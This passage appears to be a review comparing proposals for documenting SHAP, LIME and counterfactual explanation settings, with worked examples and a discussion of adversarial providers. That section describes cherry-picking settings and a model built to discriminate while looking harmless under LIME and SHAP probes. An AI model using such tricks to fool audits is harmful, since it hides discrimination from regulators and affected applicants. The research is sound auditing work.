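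Pliatsika's version of this card is less informative in two places. Its context entry is only "Local", which leaves out the agent's question. Its entry for the filling-in rule is "Independence", which a reader could mistake for a fact about the data. Height and gender are actually dependent, because every woman on the waiting list is taller than 50. The conditional rule would therefore have no match for a woman with a height of 47, so users cannot combine the settings freely.

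### What the other proposals record

Sarpong and Commey published a ten-item checklist in July 2026 that also covers other additive attributions, such as integrated gradients. Authors who follow it report their settings, the method's mathematical properties, any sampling error, tests of faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses. They also report a sanity check, such as replacing the model's trained weights with random ones. If the explanation barely changes, it can't reveal much about what the model learned.

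Their example is a tree model that predicts default from 14 features. The filled-in checklist lists the probability of default as the output, marginal filling-in as the rule and 1,000 training cases as the comparison group. It includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It also lists "exact computation; no sampling error", which is true for those 1,000 cases, but a different 1,000 could give slightly different values. The checklist has no item for the explanation's recipient or purpose.

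*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. For a smart coffee machine, the group could be consumers, maintenance workers or software developers. One earlier definition required that any representative of the group actually understand, but the new one also allows partial explanations. But two people could agree on the group, context and goal and still choose different comparison data for SHAP.

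In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) regard an explanation as a statistic, like an average, that condenses a complicated function into a few numbers. A statistic has an interpretation only if it is clearly linked to a question that people ask. Counterfactuals meet this condition because they answer "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attributions don't, because attribution methods give such different answers to "which features are important?" that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

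Stating the settings only partly answers this objection, because each method could still measure something narrower than importance. The contestant's card closely fits her agent's question, but the −0.57 for gender is the average of two values: −0.38 if gender becomes known before height, and −0.76 if height becomes known first. The agent has no reason to care about that order, so the exact number is still hard to interpret.

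Günther and colleagues instead propose Explanation Cards, which list the conclusions a recipient can draw. One card advises a refused loan applicant to increase her savings to 100 Deutsche marks. It says the advice also holds for any higher amount, as long as she doesn't open a current account. Her housing makes no difference, according to the card, but a new job might. For SHAP, the card plots a patient's attributions alongside a band showing how much the prediction changes when the provider varies one feature for similar patients. A wide band means the doctor should not use the attributions to predict the effect of that feature.

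| Proposal | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley Card | The purpose and the settings of the calculation | Whether the values support a particular conclusion |
| Ten-item checklist | The settings, tests and known weaknesses | The recipient and the purpose |
| Leue and colleagues' definition | The recipient group, context and goal | The settings of the calculation |
| Explanation Card | Which conclusions are valid | The format, which designers must adapt to each method and use |

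Other proposals call for recording more than the final explanation. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, suggests evidence records that link each claim in an explanation to its sources, assumptions and limitations. *Explanation for Whom?* starts with a developer and a regulator who read the same attribution plot and disagree about whether it explains anything. It proposes a single record of the decision that contains answers to several legitimate questions and shows where those answers differ.

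### When a record can omit an item

A complete record can be long, so it is useful to know when an item makes no difference.

**Neighbourhood.** The gradient of a linear model f = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d is (β₁, …, β_d) everywhere, so it does not depend on the neighbourhood. A linear approximation g fitted to the model's outputs also recovers these coefficients if no feature is an exact linear function of the others in the altered inputs, because g = f is then the only fit with zero error.

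This result fails when the fit penalises large coefficients. Suppose f = βx, the altered inputs vary around x with variance s², and the fit adds a penalty of λb² for a slope of b. The fitted slope minimises s²(β − b)² + λb², so b = βs²/(s² + λ). If s² = λ, the fitted slope is half the true one, and a narrower neighbourhood (smaller s²) shrinks it further.

**Comparison group.** The marginal Shapley values of a linear model depend on the comparison group only through each feature's average, so the record can list the averages instead of the full group. The averages are not enough for a nonlinear model, as the example of the lender with an income cut-off showed.

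**Filling-in rule.** If the features are independent, learning the values of the features in S does not change the distribution of the others. The conditional average E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] then equals the marginal average E[f(x_S, X_rest)] for every S, so both rules give the same Shapley values. The uniform rule can still give different values.

The features must be independent within the comparison group, not just in the population. Suppose half of all applicants have a high income, half have high savings, and income and savings are independent. A lender accepts anyone with at least one of them. Two thirds of accepted applicants have high savings, but only half of those with a high income have high savings. Switching the comparison group from all applicants to accepted ones therefore makes the filling-in rule matter again.

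Sarpong and Commey add that the two rules agree only when the features are independent, but this is too strong. Suppose the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally likely. The features are dependent, but each averages zero whatever the other's value, so the rules agree for every linear model. They disagree for f = x₂², where the marginal values at (1, 0) are (0, −0.5) and the conditional values are (−0.25, −0.25). The features are uncorrelated, so a lack of correlation does not justify omitting the rule when the model is nonlinear.

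**Foil and output scale.** With two classes, the foil is always the class that wasn't predicted, but the output scale can still vary, and it can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose a one-feature model gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying. In a comparison group of four, three people have a 20% chance and one has 99.9%. The group's average probability is 40%, so the feature's attribution is +0.10. Many tools instead compute attributions for the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The applicant's log-odds are 0 and the group's average is 0.69, so the attribution becomes −0.69.

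In one of Pliatsika's examples, the outcome function leaves the output unchanged because the outcome is binary, but the record would still need to include the scale. The scale matters less for gradients. For every feature, the slope of the probability is p(1 − p) times the slope of the log-odds, so changing the scale does not change their signs or ranking. Counterfactuals and sufficient reasons for the predicted class do not depend on the scale.

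A **selection rule** is needed only when a prediction has more than one minimal sufficient reason. There is only one exactly when the necessary features, those in every sufficient reason, are sufficient by themselves. If they are, every other sufficient reason contains them plus something unneeded, so they form the only minimal one. Conversely, dropping unneeded features from any sufficient reason leads to a minimal one. If there is only one minimal reason, every sufficient reason therefore contains it, so all its features are necessary.

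A practical test is therefore to find the necessary features and check whether they are sufficient together. They are sufficient in the "a and b" example, but not in the "a or b" example or in Greg's case, so a tool that showed Greg one reason had to select it from several.

**Grouping of features.** If a model adds up separate contributions from each feature, then with marginal filling-in, the attribution for a group of features is the sum of their separate attributions, because the group adds the same amount whenever it joins. Interactions between features can change this. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if a patient's systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and cholesterol are all high, and the baseline patient has normal values. Explained separately, each feature gets one third, so the two pressures together get two thirds. If a doctor combines the two pressures into one feature, that feature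 gets one half.

**Warnings about inference.** An additive model also makes the band on a SHAP Explanation Card unnecessary. Günther and colleagues extend this to models that are nearly additive in a region. If each of d SHAP values has an average variance of at most ε given the value of its own feature, an additive model fits f in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features and ε = 0.0001, this allows a typical error of 0.1. That is large for a probability, so the provider may still need to show the band.

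### Getting from a goal to the settings

A card records which settings someone chose, but there is no agreed way to choose them. Pliatsika suggests comparing with the whole population for an audit and with similar people for recourse, and calls for research to match goals with settings more systematically. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found that 26.5% had been unsure how to set a method's parameters. They point out that even for LIME, it is unclear which aspect of an explanation the neighbourhood is supposed to control.

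One alternative is to make everyone use the same settings, usually marginal filling-in over the training data. This would make explanations easier to compare and give recipients less to read. Pliatsika replies that everyone would also get an answer to the same question, whether or not they had asked it. The contestant's agent, for example, would have received an answer about muscle mass. Another suggestion is that full causal knowledge would identify a single correct Shapley value, but someone would still have to choose the comparison group and the outcome to explain.

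Recipients may not understand the card either. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% of respondents had found it difficult to explain results to end users. Bordt and colleagues think most explanation methods, except counterfactuals, will mainly help experts. They compare these methods to p-values, which require training and which even scientists often misinterpret. The checklist for the credit model includes "infidelity = 0.012", which could help another researcher but would mean nothing to most refused applicants. Explanation Cards are better suited to applicants because the provider has to work out what the numbers imply.

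### Providers who choose a convenient explanation

A provider may not want to give the most relevant explanation. In an earlier paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues consider providers who want explanations that nobody can contest. Such a provider can choose the explanation method, its parameters and the reference data, and influence the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. They argue that this gives the provider enough freedom to produce such explanations, even if it does not design the model to fool a particular method.

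Disclosure only partly limits this freedom. Four filling-in rules, three comparison groups and two output scales make 24 combinations. A lender could try them all and publish the explanation that gives sex the smallest attribution, together with an accurate card. The applicant would see the chosen settings but not the 23 rejected results.

A provider can also hide behaviour in the model itself. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless. Both methods run the model on many unrealistic inputs, and the model can behave differently on those than on real people's data. An accurate list of settings would not expose the discrimination.

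A stronger safeguard is to fix the settings before a dispute arises, or to let the recipient choose the comparison. US lending rules partly fix the settings by describing two comparison groups, though a lender can still choose between them. In the EU, technical standards under the AI Act could do more. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. According to Günther and colleagues, this requirement will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into certain regulated products. They argue that Explanation Cards could help providers comply.

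### Simpler models and direct queries

Some researchers would rather avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models where feasible, but note that many modern systems, including large language models, have no known equivalent that is interpretable by design.

Bordt and colleagues give the example of a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. A doctor can read from the curves how the prediction would change if one feature changed, without choosing a neighbourhood or a filling-in rule. The curves can't show whether the model would in practice discriminate against a disadvantaged group, because that also depends on who the patients are.

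Some ambiguity remains even when a model is readable. Anyone could read the model 2a + b at the start, but whether b raised the output still depended on the comparison. A readable model lets people work out the answer for any comparison they like, so they depend less on the provider's choice. This does not help someone whom an opaque model has already refused.

The other alternative is to query the model to measure the property of interest. Bordt and colleagues recommend this whenever a suitable measure exists, so an auditor should calculate a fairness measure instead of trying to infer fairness from SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues give similar advice for questions about small changes to a feature.

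Explanations can still suggest what to query. When Pliatsika examined applicants whom the survival-show network had wrongly rejected, their attributions suggested that the network underestimated the effect of height. Changing only their height then showed that the network's cut-off was about 50.3 instead of 50. Pliatsika acknowledges that this test doesn't require the attributions, but they provided a specific hypothesis.

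Like direct queries, an Explanation Card requires running the model on many altered inputs, but the provider does this and reports the results. The recipient doesn't need access to the model, but has to trust the provider to choose the inputs and report the results fairly.

### Evidence that disclosure helps

There is little direct evidence that these records help people. Pliatsika demonstrates the Shapley Card with worked examples, and Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether Explanation Cards reduce misinterpretation to future work. They cite a 2024 study by VanNostrand and colleagues, which found that people understood counterfactuals describing a region more easily than those describing a single point. The loan card applies this idea by giving a range of savings for which the advice holds.

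The fraud experiment by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues gives an indirect reason to disclose which version of Shapley values an explanation uses. Participants saw the same interface throughout and did not know which version they were using, yet some versions raised their confidence without raising their accuracy. The experiment did not test whether telling participants the version would have corrected this.

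Common quality measures did not predict people's reactions either. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence, although designers often assume they are easier to use. A checklist could therefore include good scores for an explanation that its recipients find unhelpful.

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post, argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task the method improves and describe how people would use it. The same standard could apply to cards. Researchers could give refused applicants the same counterfactual with either no card, a card listing the settings, or a card listing the valid conclusions, and then ask which changes would get them the loan. Measuring accuracy and confidence separately would show whether a card helps people answer correctly or only makes them more confident.
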